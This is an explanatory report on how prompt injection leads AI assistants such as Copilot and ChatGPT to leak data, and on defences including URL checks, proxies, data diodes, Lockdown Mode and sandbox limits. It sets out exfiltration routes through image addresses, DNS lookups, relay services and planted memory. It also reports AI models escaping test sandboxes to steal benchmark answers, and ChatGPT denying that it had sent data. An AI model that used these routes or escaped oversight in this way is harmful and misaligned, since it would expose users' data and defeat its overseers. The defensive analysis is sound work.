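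This is a leak through a tool call, like the one through the hospital's web tool, and doesn't involve image or browser policies. To monitoring software, the request looked like one for any other page that Copilot summarises. The Varonis researchers had learned of the undocumented setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why it couldn't run a prompt automatically. Its answers described the setting and the protections around it. The United Nations University (UNU) gives CoSnitch a score of 8.8, well above SearchLeak's. Both attacks needed one click and could reach a person's email, so the scores are a poor guide to how much a user could have lost.

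### The three ReLeak attacks

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that had found EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question.

Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions, but it missed all three attacks. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot wouldn't follow blunt commands in an email, but the researchers could disguise them as legitimate requests. Such a filter has to classify text by its meaning, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until the filter gets it wrong. Cato's researchers had AI agents do much of this work. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that the agents wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals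 and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers could presumably do the same.

One of the attacks sent data out by the same route as SearchLeak but didn't need the user to click anything. Copilot put confidential text into the address of an image, the browser loaded the image through Bing, and Bing's servers passed the text to an outside server. The researchers reported their findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, weeks after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak, so that fix must have left some way to use Bing as a relay. Tamilselvan (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft*, explains that the browser's policy controls where the browser loads an image from, but not what a Microsoft server does next.

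Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. In another attack, the researchers got it to save a file containing a link whose address included confidential text. Microsoft's servers requested the address between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, although nobody had opened the file. Someone watching the conversation would therefore not have seen the leak. The researchers thought the timing and form of the requests were consistent with automatic link inspection. If so, the data left through a service that was probably meant to protect users.

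The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs that the model writes. Microsoft's documentation describes the interpreter as an isolated machine with no network traffic in or out, but the researchers' code sent confidential data straight to an external server. According to Tamilselvan, this was possible because a program can ignore its own connection settings but not a block in the network.

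Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft rated the code interpreter flaw critical. Antipov said its CVSS score was originally 7.4 but could not confirm public scores for the other two flaws. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools can use the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

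Cato knew of no customer who had suffered any of these attacks, and Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used CoSnitch. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install the fixes but couldn't speed them up. The Bing relay in ReLeak stayed open for about three months after Cato's report, and CoSnitch for about eight months after Varonis reported it in December 2025. A hospital that used Copilot during that time would have depended on nobody else finding the same flaws.

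### When a trusted domain forwards the request

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the image attack in ReLeak exploit the same flaw. In each case, the browser sent a request because its domain was on the list of allowed domains. A server at that domain then contacted a different domain that was not on the list, so the data leaked even though the browser had enforced the policy correctly.

A list of permitted domains is only as strict as the services at those domains. If the hospital permits one site that will fetch any address a user supplies, it has in effect permitted the whole internet. Many useful services do this, including web page translators and image resizers. Taler advises companies to check their lists and treat any domain that fetches addresses for others as a possible way out for data. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because a company can't see everything that another company's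 servers will do. Microsoft missed this behaviour in its own search engine.

Redirects cause a similar problem. OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites use them, so a link can begin at a trusted domain and end at an attacker's. Checking only the first domain doesn't catch the redirect.

The lists also tend to grow. Rehberger's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, published on Embrace The Red, describes another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft finished fixing on 5 March 2026. A new Copilot feature displayed small web pages inside the chat. It removed ordinary images from these pages but had a looser policy for fonts, which a page can also load from another site. The user would normally have had to switch to the page view for the leak to work, but planted text could get Copilot to show it. In a demonstration, Copilot leaked the contents of an email after the user opened a shared Word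 document and typed only a greeting.

Rehberger also found that the policy differed between Microsoft sites that used the same assistant. Some lists included test environments and domains that individual employees seemed to have added. Rehberger concluded that these policies were not a reliable barrier for Copilot.

Memory can make such a leak permanent. Rehberger planted an instruction in a harmless-looking document, and Copilot saved it as a note about the user. From then on, whenever the user pasted a password into any conversation, Copilot displayed a page that sent the password out in the web address of a font. Microsoft reported this fixed in December 2025. Varonis found that a web page could plant lasting instructions in the consumer Copilot in much the same way, and that they would remain even after the user changed their password. According to Microsoft's documentation as of April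 2026, changes to memory in the business version left no entry in the audit log, so an investigator would have had little evidence to work with.

Some companies respond to such attacks by limiting what the assistant can read. This reduces the possible loss, but, as Tamilselvan notes, permission to read a document isn't permission to send it outside the company. The hospital's agent needs the patient's file, so the hospital would have to restrict what is displayed instead. It could show every draft as plain text, with no images, previews or clickable links. This would remove little of use, since a referral letter doesn't need pictures from the web. The hospital would also have to remove the formatting before the browser showed anything, because SearchLeak got through when Microsoft's clean-up came too late.

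### OpenAI's check on whole addresses

A general assistant can't give up links and images so easily, because people use it to find things on the web. OpenAI published a different approach for ChatGPT and its agents in January 2026. Instead of asking whether a domain is trustworthy, the software asks whether the exact address was already public. It works in four steps:

1. A crawler, a program that goes from page to page as a search engine's does, records the addresses it finds on the public web. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
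2. When an agent is about to open a page or load an image automatically, the software compares the complete address with the crawler's index.
3. If the address is in the index, the agent may load it without asking.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. The warning explains that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation, and it displays the address.

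The check works because adding a stolen secret to an address changes the address. A reference site's page about a heart drug has the same address for everyone, and the crawler may well have visited it. An address that ends with the woman's name and diagnoses didn't exist until the model wrote it, so it can't be in an index built without access to the conversation. Unlike a pattern-matching filter, the check therefore works just as well if the model has encoded or translated the text.

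The check would also do better than a domain list against an attack like SearchLeak. The image address in that attack belonged to Bing, so the list approved it. But the full address contained the subject line of a private email, so no crawler would have found it on the public web. The check also makes redirects less dangerous. An attacker can still use a public address that forwards visitors to a hostile site, but that address can't contain anything from the conversation.

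OpenAI also objects to domain lists because they annoy people. A short list leads to constant warnings, and people learn to click through them. The index is meant to keep warnings rare, but how rare they would be depends on the work. A hospital's links to its own scans and records are private, so no public index would contain them, and the hospital would need a separate rule for its internal servers.

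The warning is also the weakest part of the design, because it relies on the reader to decide. A doctor who sees a patient's name in an unfamiliar address will probably stop, but may assume that an address containing a long string of letters and digits, which is how encoded data looks, is a normal link. An organisation with strict requirements could refuse every address that isn't in the index, though this would also block some legitimate pages.

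OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. The company doesn't promise that a page is truthful or free of planted instructions, or that a site won't trick the user in some other way. The agent can still read a malicious page and do something harmful with another tool. It can also leak a little information through its choice of which public addresses to open. OpenAI presents the check as one layer among several, alongside training the model to resist planted text and monitoring what it does.

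### Uneven adoption

Rehberger had reported the image leak in ChatGPT almost three years before OpenAI got this far. At the time, OpenAI had no programme for rewarding people who report flaws, and Rehberger writes that there was little interest in fixing the leak. OpenAI added a first check on addresses in December 2023 but didn't explain how it decided which ones were safe. Rehberger figured out some of the check's rules and presented ways around it at a security conference in 2024. OpenAI's apps for Macs and iPhones didn't have the check, so the same answer could be safe in one OpenAI product and leak data in another. Around August 2025, OpenAI made changes that stopped the attacks Rehberger had presented.

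Rehberger calls the new check a significant improvement, but worries that not every developer at OpenAI will know about it and use it. As the ReLeak attack through saved files shows, an assistant could check every address before loading a page or showing an image and still leak data through a document scanner that another team built without the check. Every new feature that can request an address needs the same protection, but the people who add it may not think of the feature as part of the assistant.

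Other companies also have to adopt the idea. Google uses a similar check, but Rehberger wrote in 2026 that Microsoft's Copilots probably didn't yet. The image attack in ReLeak suggests that they still didn't in the summer, because a check on the full address should have blocked an image request containing confidential text, whichever domain the request went to first.

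## Closing the network around an agent

A check on links protects only the features that developers have added it to. The hospital can also put a control in the network that connects the agent's machine to everything else. Any request to the outside has to cross that network, whether it comes from the web tool, a document scanner or a program the agent has just written. The doctors' computers need the same control, because their browsers display what the agent writes.

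| Design | What enforces it | What it guarantees | What it leaves open | What work it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with an allowlist | Software on a separate machine | The agent connects only to listed destinations | Anything the listed destinations accept or pass on | Browsing the open web |
| Private network with no internet route | The settings of routers and firewalls | The agent's machine can't reach the internet directly | Wrong settings, and neighbouring machines that do have a route | Live web pages, outside services, remote models |
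| Data diode pointing inward | A link that physically carries data one way | Nothing leaves through that link | Hostile files coming in, and any other connection | Anything that needs a reply from outside |
| Air gap | The absence of any connection | No network traffic crosses | Disks, people and physical signals | Automatic updates and feeds |

### An allowlist on a separate machine

Suppose the hospital wants its agent to look up drug interactions on a medical reference site again. It blocks every direct connection from the agent's machine to the internet, so the only way out is through a proxy, a program that makes requests on behalf of other machines. The proxy has an allowlist that contains only the reference site, and it rejects requests to any other destination. A list of forbidden sites would be much weaker because it would miss any domain an attacker registers later.

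The proxy should run on a different machine from the agent. An agent that can run programs may be able to get around the settings of its own machine, as the ReLeak researchers' code did in Copilot.

An allowlist controls where a request goes but not what it contains, so an attacker can still collect data through a listed site that forwards requests, as Bing did, or lets anyone open an account and receive messages. The hospital can reduce this risk by also restricting the type of request. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows such settings for Codex, where a developer can choose which domains and types of request to permit. But browsers and sites normally encrypt their traffic, so a simple proxy can read the name of the site but not the page. To check more, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and then it also holds sensitive data and belongs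 inside the boundary.

Name lookups need their own control. Before a computer contacts a site, it sends a name server a request for the site's numerical address. If that server doesn't have the address, it forwards the request, which eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. A lookup for a made-up name that contains a diagnosis can therefore reach an attacker who owns the domain, even if a firewall blocks the connection that would have followed. According to *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026), ChatGPT's environment for running code had this gap until February 2026. The hospital can close the gap by having its own name server resolve only internal names and forward nothing, and by having the proxy look up outside names only after checking them against the list.

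### Keys, logs and updates

The agent needs credentials to open the records system and perhaps a paid reference site. If those credentials are in its files, planted text could get the agent to read them and send them to an attacker, who could then use them from anywhere.

A small, separate process that runs beside the agent can hold the keys instead. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes this design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The agent sends its request without a key, and the process adds the key, forwards the request to the outside service and returns the answer. The process can also limit the size and number of requests. An attacker who fools the agent can misuse the service while the agent is running, but can't steal the key.

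*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) applies the same idea in an open-source platform for running agents. The platform runs each tool in its own container, a compartment with separate files and processes. It gives a secret only to the container that needs it, and never to the one that runs the agent.

But hiding a key does not reduce what it allows. If the hospital's key opens every patient record, a fooled agent can still read them all through the separate process. The hospital would do better to issue a key that opens only the record of the patient the doctor is seeing.

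Logs are easy to forget, but a useful log of an agent's work contains patient data because it includes prompts and tool results. Many companies send their logs to an outside monitoring service, and Maiti lists two, Grafana and Sentry, among the services for which agents need credentials. The hospital therefore has to keep its log server inside the boundary, and the agent should be able to add entries but not change old ones. Programs also send error reports and usage statistics to their makers, which refusal by default blocks. The proxy's list of refused requests will probably show a few such programs that nobody knew about.

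The agent's machine can install updates from an internal server, called a mirror, instead of downloading them directly from each vendor. Another machine, which holds no patient data, downloads each update, checks the vendor's digital signature and copies the update to the mirror. A valid signature shows who published an update, but the update could still be harmful.

### What an audit of nine agents found

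Maiti's company serves major hospital networks through its subsidiaries. Its nine agents used OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with Claude as the model, and each had its own virtual machine in Google's cloud. On 11 March 2026 the company audited them all, using another AI agent that could log in to every machine.

The audit found four serious problems on three of the machines. One agent's shell configuration file, which the command line loads when it starts, contained 12 keys, including one for GitHub and one for the service that ran the model. On two machines, any program could read the file holding all the agent's stored credentials. Another machine had an exposed key for the model service. The company fixed all four problems the same day, but some less serious ones, such as files of access tokens in the agents' working folders, were still unfixed when Maiti wrote.

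People had put the keys where the agents could use them, which is the usual way to get an agent working, so none of this required an attacker or a clever prompt.

The company also tightened the network in stages. On 3 February the machines had no firewall. The 16 February version had one that refused all incoming connections except remote administration, but the agents could still send anything anywhere. On 9 March the company began to record outgoing connections and filter name lookups. Filtering lookups is a weak barrier, because a program can connect to a numerical address without looking up a name.

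In *Caging the Agents*, the allowlist for each agent and the separate process for keys are part of a design that the company was still moving towards. The paper's summary presents both controls as deployed, but its comparison of versions marks them as targets. The summary also reports on 90 days of operation, while the dated steps span about five weeks. The paper is good evidence of how keys get exposed in practice, but it does not measure how many leaks an allowlist would stop.

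Under the planned lists, research agents may contact only Anthropic, GitHub and Linear, a project-management service. Operations agents may contact only Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. These limits should prevent an agent from sending data to an arbitrary mail server or web address, as Maiti expects. But anyone can open an account on GitHub or Telegram, so an attacker could try to receive the data there. The coding agents that posted 13,000 screenshots on GitHub were using a site that the research agents' list would have permitted.

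Maiti also warns about upkeep. The rules use IP addresses, and large services change theirs often as they move traffic between servers. Unless someone updates the list regularly or installs software that follows the changes, a permitted service will suddenly stop working. (A proxy that checks domain names avoids most of this.) Developers also ask for temporary access to new destinations, and each exception remains an opening until someone removes it.

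### Taking away the route

If the hospital keeps its own copy of the drug reference, the agent no longer needs the proxy. The hospital can put the agent, the records and the copy on a private network whose routers have no path to the internet. Nobody then has to judge which outside sites are safe, because the agent can't reach any of them. The model has to run inside this network too, since data could leave through a connection to an outside model provider.

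Routers and firewalls are still software with settings, so an administrator can add a route by mistake, or an attacker who breaks into the firewall can add one. In a large hospital, it is also hard to be sure that no forgotten path remains.

Neighbouring machines are a more ordinary problem. The hospital's mail server has to reach the internet, and it may be on the same private network as the agent. If the agent can send it a message, patient data can pass through the mail server to the internet, even though the agent's own machine has no route there. The hospital therefore also needs to block connections between its internal machines by default.

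Benkovich and Valkov designed Agyn on the assumption that an agent should not be trusted just because it runs inside the network. The platform creates a cryptographic identity for each agent when the agent starts and deletes it when the agent stops. The agent can connect only to the services that a policy allows for that identity. In the hospital, those would be the records system, the model and the drug reference, but not the mail server or the staff chat.

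### Hardware that carries data one way

A data diode is a network link that can physically carry data in only one direction. Story and den Besten built one from about $70 of parts in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026). Two converters turn network signals into light, and an optical fibre carries the light from the sender to the receiver. The receiver's converter has a port for transmitting light, but no fibre connects that port to the sender, and the researchers covered it with tape. Malware could take over every program on the receiving computer and still be unable to send anything back along the fibre.

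A firewall can also permit traffic in one direction only, but an attacker who finds a flaw in it can rewrite its rules. Story and den Besten note that AI is speeding up the discovery of such flaws, which makes a physical barrier more attractive. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021), a paper on power grid control systems, reports that data diodes are the only devices to have received the highest grade in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security. Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, and their main users are militaries, intelligence agencies and nuclear power plants.

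The direction of the link determines what it protects. A power plant points its diode outward, so that engineers elsewhere can see its readings but nobody can send it commands. The hospital has to point its diode inward, so that drug data can enter and patient data can't leave. This follows the Bell–LaPadula model, a formal account of secrecy that armed forces use for classified files. In simplified form, it permits a flow of information from A to B only under one condition:

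A → B is allowed only if level(A) ≤ level(B)

Here the level indicates how secret the information is. A public drug database has a low level and patient records have a high one, so data may flow from the database to the records but not back. If the hardware enforces this one-way flow, the records stay confidential even when an attacker controls the computer that holds them.

Most network software doesn't work over a one-way link because it waits for the other side to confirm that data has arrived. Operators therefore add a program on each side that imitates the other side. The receiver also can't ask for lost data again. Story and den Besten measured these losses by sending one gigabit of data 10,000 times with each of several programs. Netcat, a common general-purpose tool, delivered all the data in 93.89% of its transfers. In tests with a simple program of their own, 99.99% of the losses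 occurred because the receiving program read too slowly and its buffer overflowed. They then wrote pydiode, which can send everything twice and lets the receiver check the result. When pydiode sent everything twice, every transfer succeeded, and the fastest version took 2.35 seconds on average. Reliability is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid diodes.

Incoming data is still a risk to the hospital, because an attacker who can put data on the link can reach the program that receives it. It helps if that program is short enough for someone to inspect. Pydiode has 1,887 lines of code. Lidi, a faster alternative, has 3,592 lines but also relies on 887,355 lines of third-party code.

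A diode also protects only its own link. In the laboratory, the researchers also connected the two computers with ordinary two-way links to run the experiment. That was harmless in a test, but in the hospital a single such link would let data bypass the diode.

The agent also can't request anything from outside the network. A nightly copy of the drug database can come in, but the agent can't search the web, because the search terms would have to go out. The finished referral letter can't leave through the diode either, so a doctor has to take it out another way, such as by printing it, and the hospital has to control that route separately.

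### What an air gap does not cover

An air gap removes the last cable and every wireless connection, but the hospital still needs to receive new drug data and software and to send letters. Staff can carry files across on USB drives, which Story and den Besten consider both cumbersome and insecure. The same drives can carry data out just as easily. An inward diode may therefore protect patient data better than an air gap that staff cross every day with a drive.

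Malware has crossed air gaps before. *Fansmitter* (2016) names two well-known cases: Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and agent.btz, which got into US military networks. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) lists infected removable media, supply chain tampering and insider help as the ways in. A software update is an especially good carrier because the hospital intends to install it.

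An agent adds a risk that a virus scanner won't catch, because an imported file may contain no malicious code, only text that the model takes as an instruction. Isolation prevents the agent from sending records out, but the text could still make the agent's work inaccurate, for example by getting it to leave an allergy out of a letter or recommend the wrong dose.

Staff can also take data out. An employee who means harm can photograph the screen, and one who is only trying to fix a fault may send patient records to a vendor. When a program fails, its vendor may ask for a support bundle, an archive of logs, settings and sometimes the contents of memory. An agent's logs may contain the records of hundreds of patients, so the hospital should treat the bundle as a release of patient data and have someone check and redact it before it is sent.

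Even a computer with no connections gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves. Malware can vary these to send information to a nearby receiver. Security researchers call this a covert channel, a way of sending information through something not meant to carry it. The rates below come from the comparison in *SPECTER*, except those for the video cable and the network lights, which come from *xLED* (2017). The times assume the fastest reported rate, a 256-bit encryption key and a 2,000-character letter at eight bits per character.

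| What carries the signal | Possible receiver | Reported rate | Time for the key | Time for the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from the processor | Heat sensor in a nearby computer | 1–8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 83 days |
| Power to a USB device | Phone, camera or antenna | 0.2–1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Magnetic field of the processor | Phone | Up to 5 bits per second | 51 seconds | 53 minutes |
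| Internal speaker | Microphone | Up to 20 bits per second | 13 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Loudspeakers | Other speakers or headphones | 10–166 bits per second | 1.5 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Radio waves from a video cable | Phone with a radio | 480 bits per second | Under 1 second | 33 seconds |
| Radio waves from USB data | Radio receiver | 160–640 bits per second | Under 1 second | 25 seconds |
| Current in the mains wiring | Sensor on the power line | 10 or 1,000 bits per second | Under 1 second | 16 seconds |
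| Light on a router or switch | Camera or light sensor | 10–1,000 bits per second | Under 1 second | 16 seconds |

Choi and colleagues added the USB power channel to this list in October 2026. Their program sent data by changing the power state of a device plugged into the computer. They read the signal from whether a phone was charging or from the light on a mouse, and also by radio, with an antenna touching the cable. The program needed administrator rights. The changes could set off notifications or interrupt the device, so an attacker would probably have to wait until nobody was at the desk. Monitoring software could detect the pattern if it recorded USB power events, but few organisations watch them.

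The receiver may be a device worn by an employee or a visitor. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) describes an infected computer that plays sounds too high for people to hear, and an infected smartwatch that picks them up and later forwards the data over its own connection. The wearer would notice nothing. Keeping phones and watches out of the room and removing speakers from the computers would stop several of the attacks in the table.

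These are laboratory results, and each attack needs malware on the computer and a receiver close by. The rates also make it hard to steal an archive. At 1,000 bits per second, a gigabyte would take about 93 days. But an attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the hospital's backups needs only the 256-bit encryption key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which considers an air-gapped cluster of AI computers, concludes that preventing the escape of every bit is "likely futile".

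Physical signals are a minor concern for the hospital's agent, which can only read files and write text. They would matter more for an agent that could run its own programs with administrator rights.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Few organisations will build a data diode for a chat assistant, but ChatGPT offers some of the same protection through an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 for the business, education and healthcare versions of ChatGPT, and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI designed it for a small number of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams.

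The mode changes or removes most features that contact the outside:

- ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of live ones.
- It may not show images in ordinary answers, and it can't fetch them from the web.
- Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sites, is off.
- Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, is off.
- Programs written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space, can't use the network.
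- ChatGPT can't download files to analyse.

Giving the model stored copies of web pages can keep data from reaching an attacker. If planted text gets the model to request an attacker's page with a patient's name in the URL, the request goes to OpenAI's store of saved pages. OpenAI states that no live request leaves its network, so the attacker never sees the name.

Ordinary code applies these limits, rather than a model deciding case by case whether a request looks safe. Such a model would have to read text that the attacker had influenced, so the attacker could try to mislead it as they misled the first model. With ordinary code, a disabled feature stays off regardless of the text. Willison (2026) considers this the crucial point in the design, and also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

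Lockdown Mode is only partly a zero-egress product. It closes routes from OpenAI's network to third parties, but the conversation still goes to OpenAI, so the hospital's data crosses the boundary before any of the limits apply. Users can also still share a conversation, and those with personal accounts can switch the mode off for a single chat.

Connected apps are probably the largest remaining opening. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every app, and administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* advises against allowing any app the company doesn't trust, and against letting even a trusted app write anything if an attacker might be able to see the result. That would rule out letting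 an app add comments to a document shared with outsiders. Reading through a trusted app is less likely to leak data directly, but it brings in private data that another feature could then leak.

Lockdown Mode has no effect on network access in Codex, so a developer who turns it on in ChatGPT still has to restrict the coding agent separately. OpenAI gives no guarantee and warns that data might still get out through enabled apps, "unforeseen combinations of capabilities, or newly discovered techniques". Researchers at the security firm Check Point did get past the mode through ChatGPT's preview of web pages, a flaw that OpenAI fixed in September, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports.

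### Work that an isolated agent can still do

Lockdown Mode seems to support the objection that isolation makes agents useless, because it protects people partly by turning the agent off. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful, but the trade is worth making for sensitive data. Willison quotes OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, who also acknowledges that the mode reduces functionality but considers it worthwhile for people at elevated risk.

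The loss from closing the network depends on whether a task needs a live connection or only information that happens to be online. If it only needs the information, the hospital can copy it into the closed network beforehand.

| Task | What the hospital has to bring inside | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising records and drafting letters | Nothing new | Nothing |
| Analysing a scan or spreadsheet | The file | Nothing |
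| Checking drug interactions | A copy of a drug database | Warnings issued since the last copy |
| Answering questions from medical literature | Copies of journals and guidelines | Anything nobody thought to copy |
| Writing and testing internal software | A mirror of the code libraries it uses | The newest versions |
| Booking patient transport | Nothing would be enough | The whole task |

The upper rows of the table cover much of what the hospital wanted its agent to do. Some of this work is possible even in Lockdown Mode, where ChatGPT can still analyse uploaded files and generate images.

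Out-of-date information is the main problem for the tasks in the middle. A drug warning from this morning won't be in a database copied last week, and a doctor may not realise it is missing. The hospital should show the date of the copy next to each answer. Another practical reason to prefer a diode to an air gap is that a diode can bring in new data every few minutes, whereas an air gap depends on how often someone carries a disk across.

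The hospital can still do some open-ended research by using two agents. One has web access but no patient data, and a doctor gives it a general question, such as how two drugs interact in people over 80. The doctor has to phrase the question so that it doesn't identify the patient. The findings go through the diode to the second agent, which holds the records. Text planted in the findings could still cause this second agent to make mistakes, but it can't send anything back through the diode.

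Isolation is a poor fit for an agent whose main job is to deal with other organisations. An agent that arranges appointments with outside clinics has to send them some information about the patient, so the hospital must decide what the agent may send.

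## How isolated code sandboxes have leaked

Many agents also write and run their own programs. If a doctor asks how a patient's kidney function has changed over 200 blood tests, a language model may get the arithmetic wrong, so the agent does better to calculate the answer with a short program. The program runs in a sandbox, such as a container or a virtual machine, that limits which files and connections it can reach.

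The sandbox matters because the code it runs may be malicious. Text planted in a spreadsheet can influence the code the model writes, and that code relies on third-party software. Amazon's code environment for agents includes more than 270 third-party packages, according to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), and an attacker who tampered with one of them could run code there.

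Users can also pass on an attack without knowing it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test in February 2026, in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude followed it in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences look for instructions that didn't come from the user, but this one did. Blocking outgoing connections would have stopped the transfer no matter who gave the instruction.

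A sandbox with "no internet access" usually blocks direct connections to outside machines. But the program still has to fetch its input, install a missing package and return a chart, so several supporting services remain available to it. Most of the leaks below went through one of these services.

| Sandbox | Intended limit | Path left open | Closed | Reported real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
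| ChatGPT's code environment | No direct requests to the internet | Name lookups | 20 February 2026 | None |
| Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter | No external access | Name lookups | 15 April 2026 | None |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | No connection to untrusted servers | A service that copies files | 19 August 2026 | None |
| OpenAI's test environment | Package downloads only | The package server | July 2026 | Yes, by the models |
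| Microsoft 365 Copilot's code interpreter | No network access | The machine under the sandbox | Mid-April 2026 | None |
| Claude Cowork | A short list of sites | Anthropic's own service | By May 2026 | None |
| Anthropic's test environments | No internet access | A direct connection | July 2026, when testing stopped | Yes, by the models |

### Name lookups

Like the hospital's network, a sandbox that blocks direct connections can still leak data through a DNS lookup for a made-up name under a domain the attacker owns.

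Each part of a name, between two dots, can hold at most 63 characters, so a long text has to go out in pieces. Encoding the text in characters that names permit also makes it about a third longer. At 60 characters per lookup:

lookups = characters × 4/3 ÷ 60

A 2,000-character referral letter would take about 45 lookups to send. The attacker can also send data back this way, because each lookup returns a numerical address that the attacker's server can choose.

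OpenAI described ChatGPT's code environment as unable to make direct requests to the internet. Ordinary connections from it did fail, but DNS lookups still worked. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) demonstrated a leak through these lookups, using a custom version of ChatGPT that posed as a personal doctor. After the user uploaded a PDF of lab results and described some symptoms, the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. The user saw no warning, and ChatGPT denied having sent anything.

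The model didn't block the transfer, because it also operated as if the environment couldn't send data out. The attacker could also send commands into the environment and read the results without either passing through the model's safety checks. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem when Check Point Research reported it, and finished the fix on 20 February. All the published attacks were demonstrations by the researchers.

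Amazon's cloud division, AWS, took longer to close the same gap. It had advertised the sandbox mode of its code interpreter as "complete isolation with no external access". On 1 September 2025, the security firm BeyondTrust told AWS that code in the sandbox could still look up public domain names. AWS released a fix in November, withdrew it within weeks, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published the flaw in March 2026. In April, *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) described a similar leak from the same sandbox, and AWS closed the gap that month.

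AWS had maintained that the service was working as intended. The sandbox needed name lookups to reach Amazon's file storage, but that doesn't explain why it could look up any name. The April fix suggests that a narrower rule had already been possible.

How much data could leak also depended on what the code could read. A default role in Amazon's starter kit gave the interpreter access to every storage folder and every managed secret in the customer's account. A hospital that used this role to analyse one spreadsheet would also have exposed the other folders and secrets in its account.

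### Services that fetch things for the sandbox

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that works with a user's mail, files and chats. A separate service with internet access copies files between the agent's sandbox and a storage area outside it. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* reports that this service would fetch any web address that code in the sandbox supplied. A hostile program could therefore send out stolen data by putting it in an address for the service to fetch. The earlier image leaks in Copilot used Bing's servers in much the same way.

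In the demonstration, the user had found a document-comparison skill online, and one of its scripts was malicious. The skill produced a proper report while the attacker read the user's Outlook mail. Pressing the stop button didn't help, because background programs kept running after the agent's turn ended. PromptArmor, a security firm, reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had dealt with it.

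OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in an environment that permitted only package downloads through an internal server. In July 2026, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server, reached a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026). JFrog, which makes the package server, has since confirmed a fix (Fortune, 2026).

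The hospital's mirror for software updates does a similar job, but another machine copies packages into it, so it doesn't fetch them on request. Although this removes one way out, the hospital would still have to stop the mirror from connecting to other internal machines, because OpenAI's models reached the internet through several such machines.

Files can also carry an attack out of the sandbox. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports research by the firm Pillar Security on programs outside the sandbox that trust what a coding agent has written inside it. Suppose the hospital's agent saves a settings file in a shared folder, and a program on the doctor's computer loads it. That program can use the doctor's internet connection, which the sandbox's limits don't cover.

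### The machine under the sandbox

Microsoft 365 Copilot's code interpreter had stricter network limits than the code interpreters in ChatGPT and AWS. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) found that the sandbox had no internet connection, no working name lookups and a proxy that refused every request. But Microsoft had not blocked network access for the sandbox's host machine, which needed the internet to download software and communicate with Microsoft's cloud.

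Ori Lahav, a researcher at the data security company Rubrik, found that code in the sandbox could reach a service belonging to the host. The service had full rights on the host and didn't check who sent it requests. Lahav could exploit flaws in the service to take control of the host from inside the sandbox and use the host's internet connection.

The sandbox held only what Copilot had put there for the current task, such as an uploaded spreadsheet, and Lahav could not reach other customers' sandboxes. But the connection also let an attacker send new requests into the victim's conversation. Copilot would carry them out with the victim's access to mail, files and calendar, then send back the answers. To start the attack, which Lahav called ChatMate, the victim only had to give Copilot a Word document that contained hidden text.

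Lahav reported the flaws on 10 February 2026, and Microsoft finished fixing them in mid-April, before Rubrik Zero Labs recorded its video of the attack. The final connection to the attacker in the video is therefore a simulation. Microsoft paid a reward of $48,000. (AWS had paid for the report on its name lookups with a $100 voucher for its merchandise shop.)

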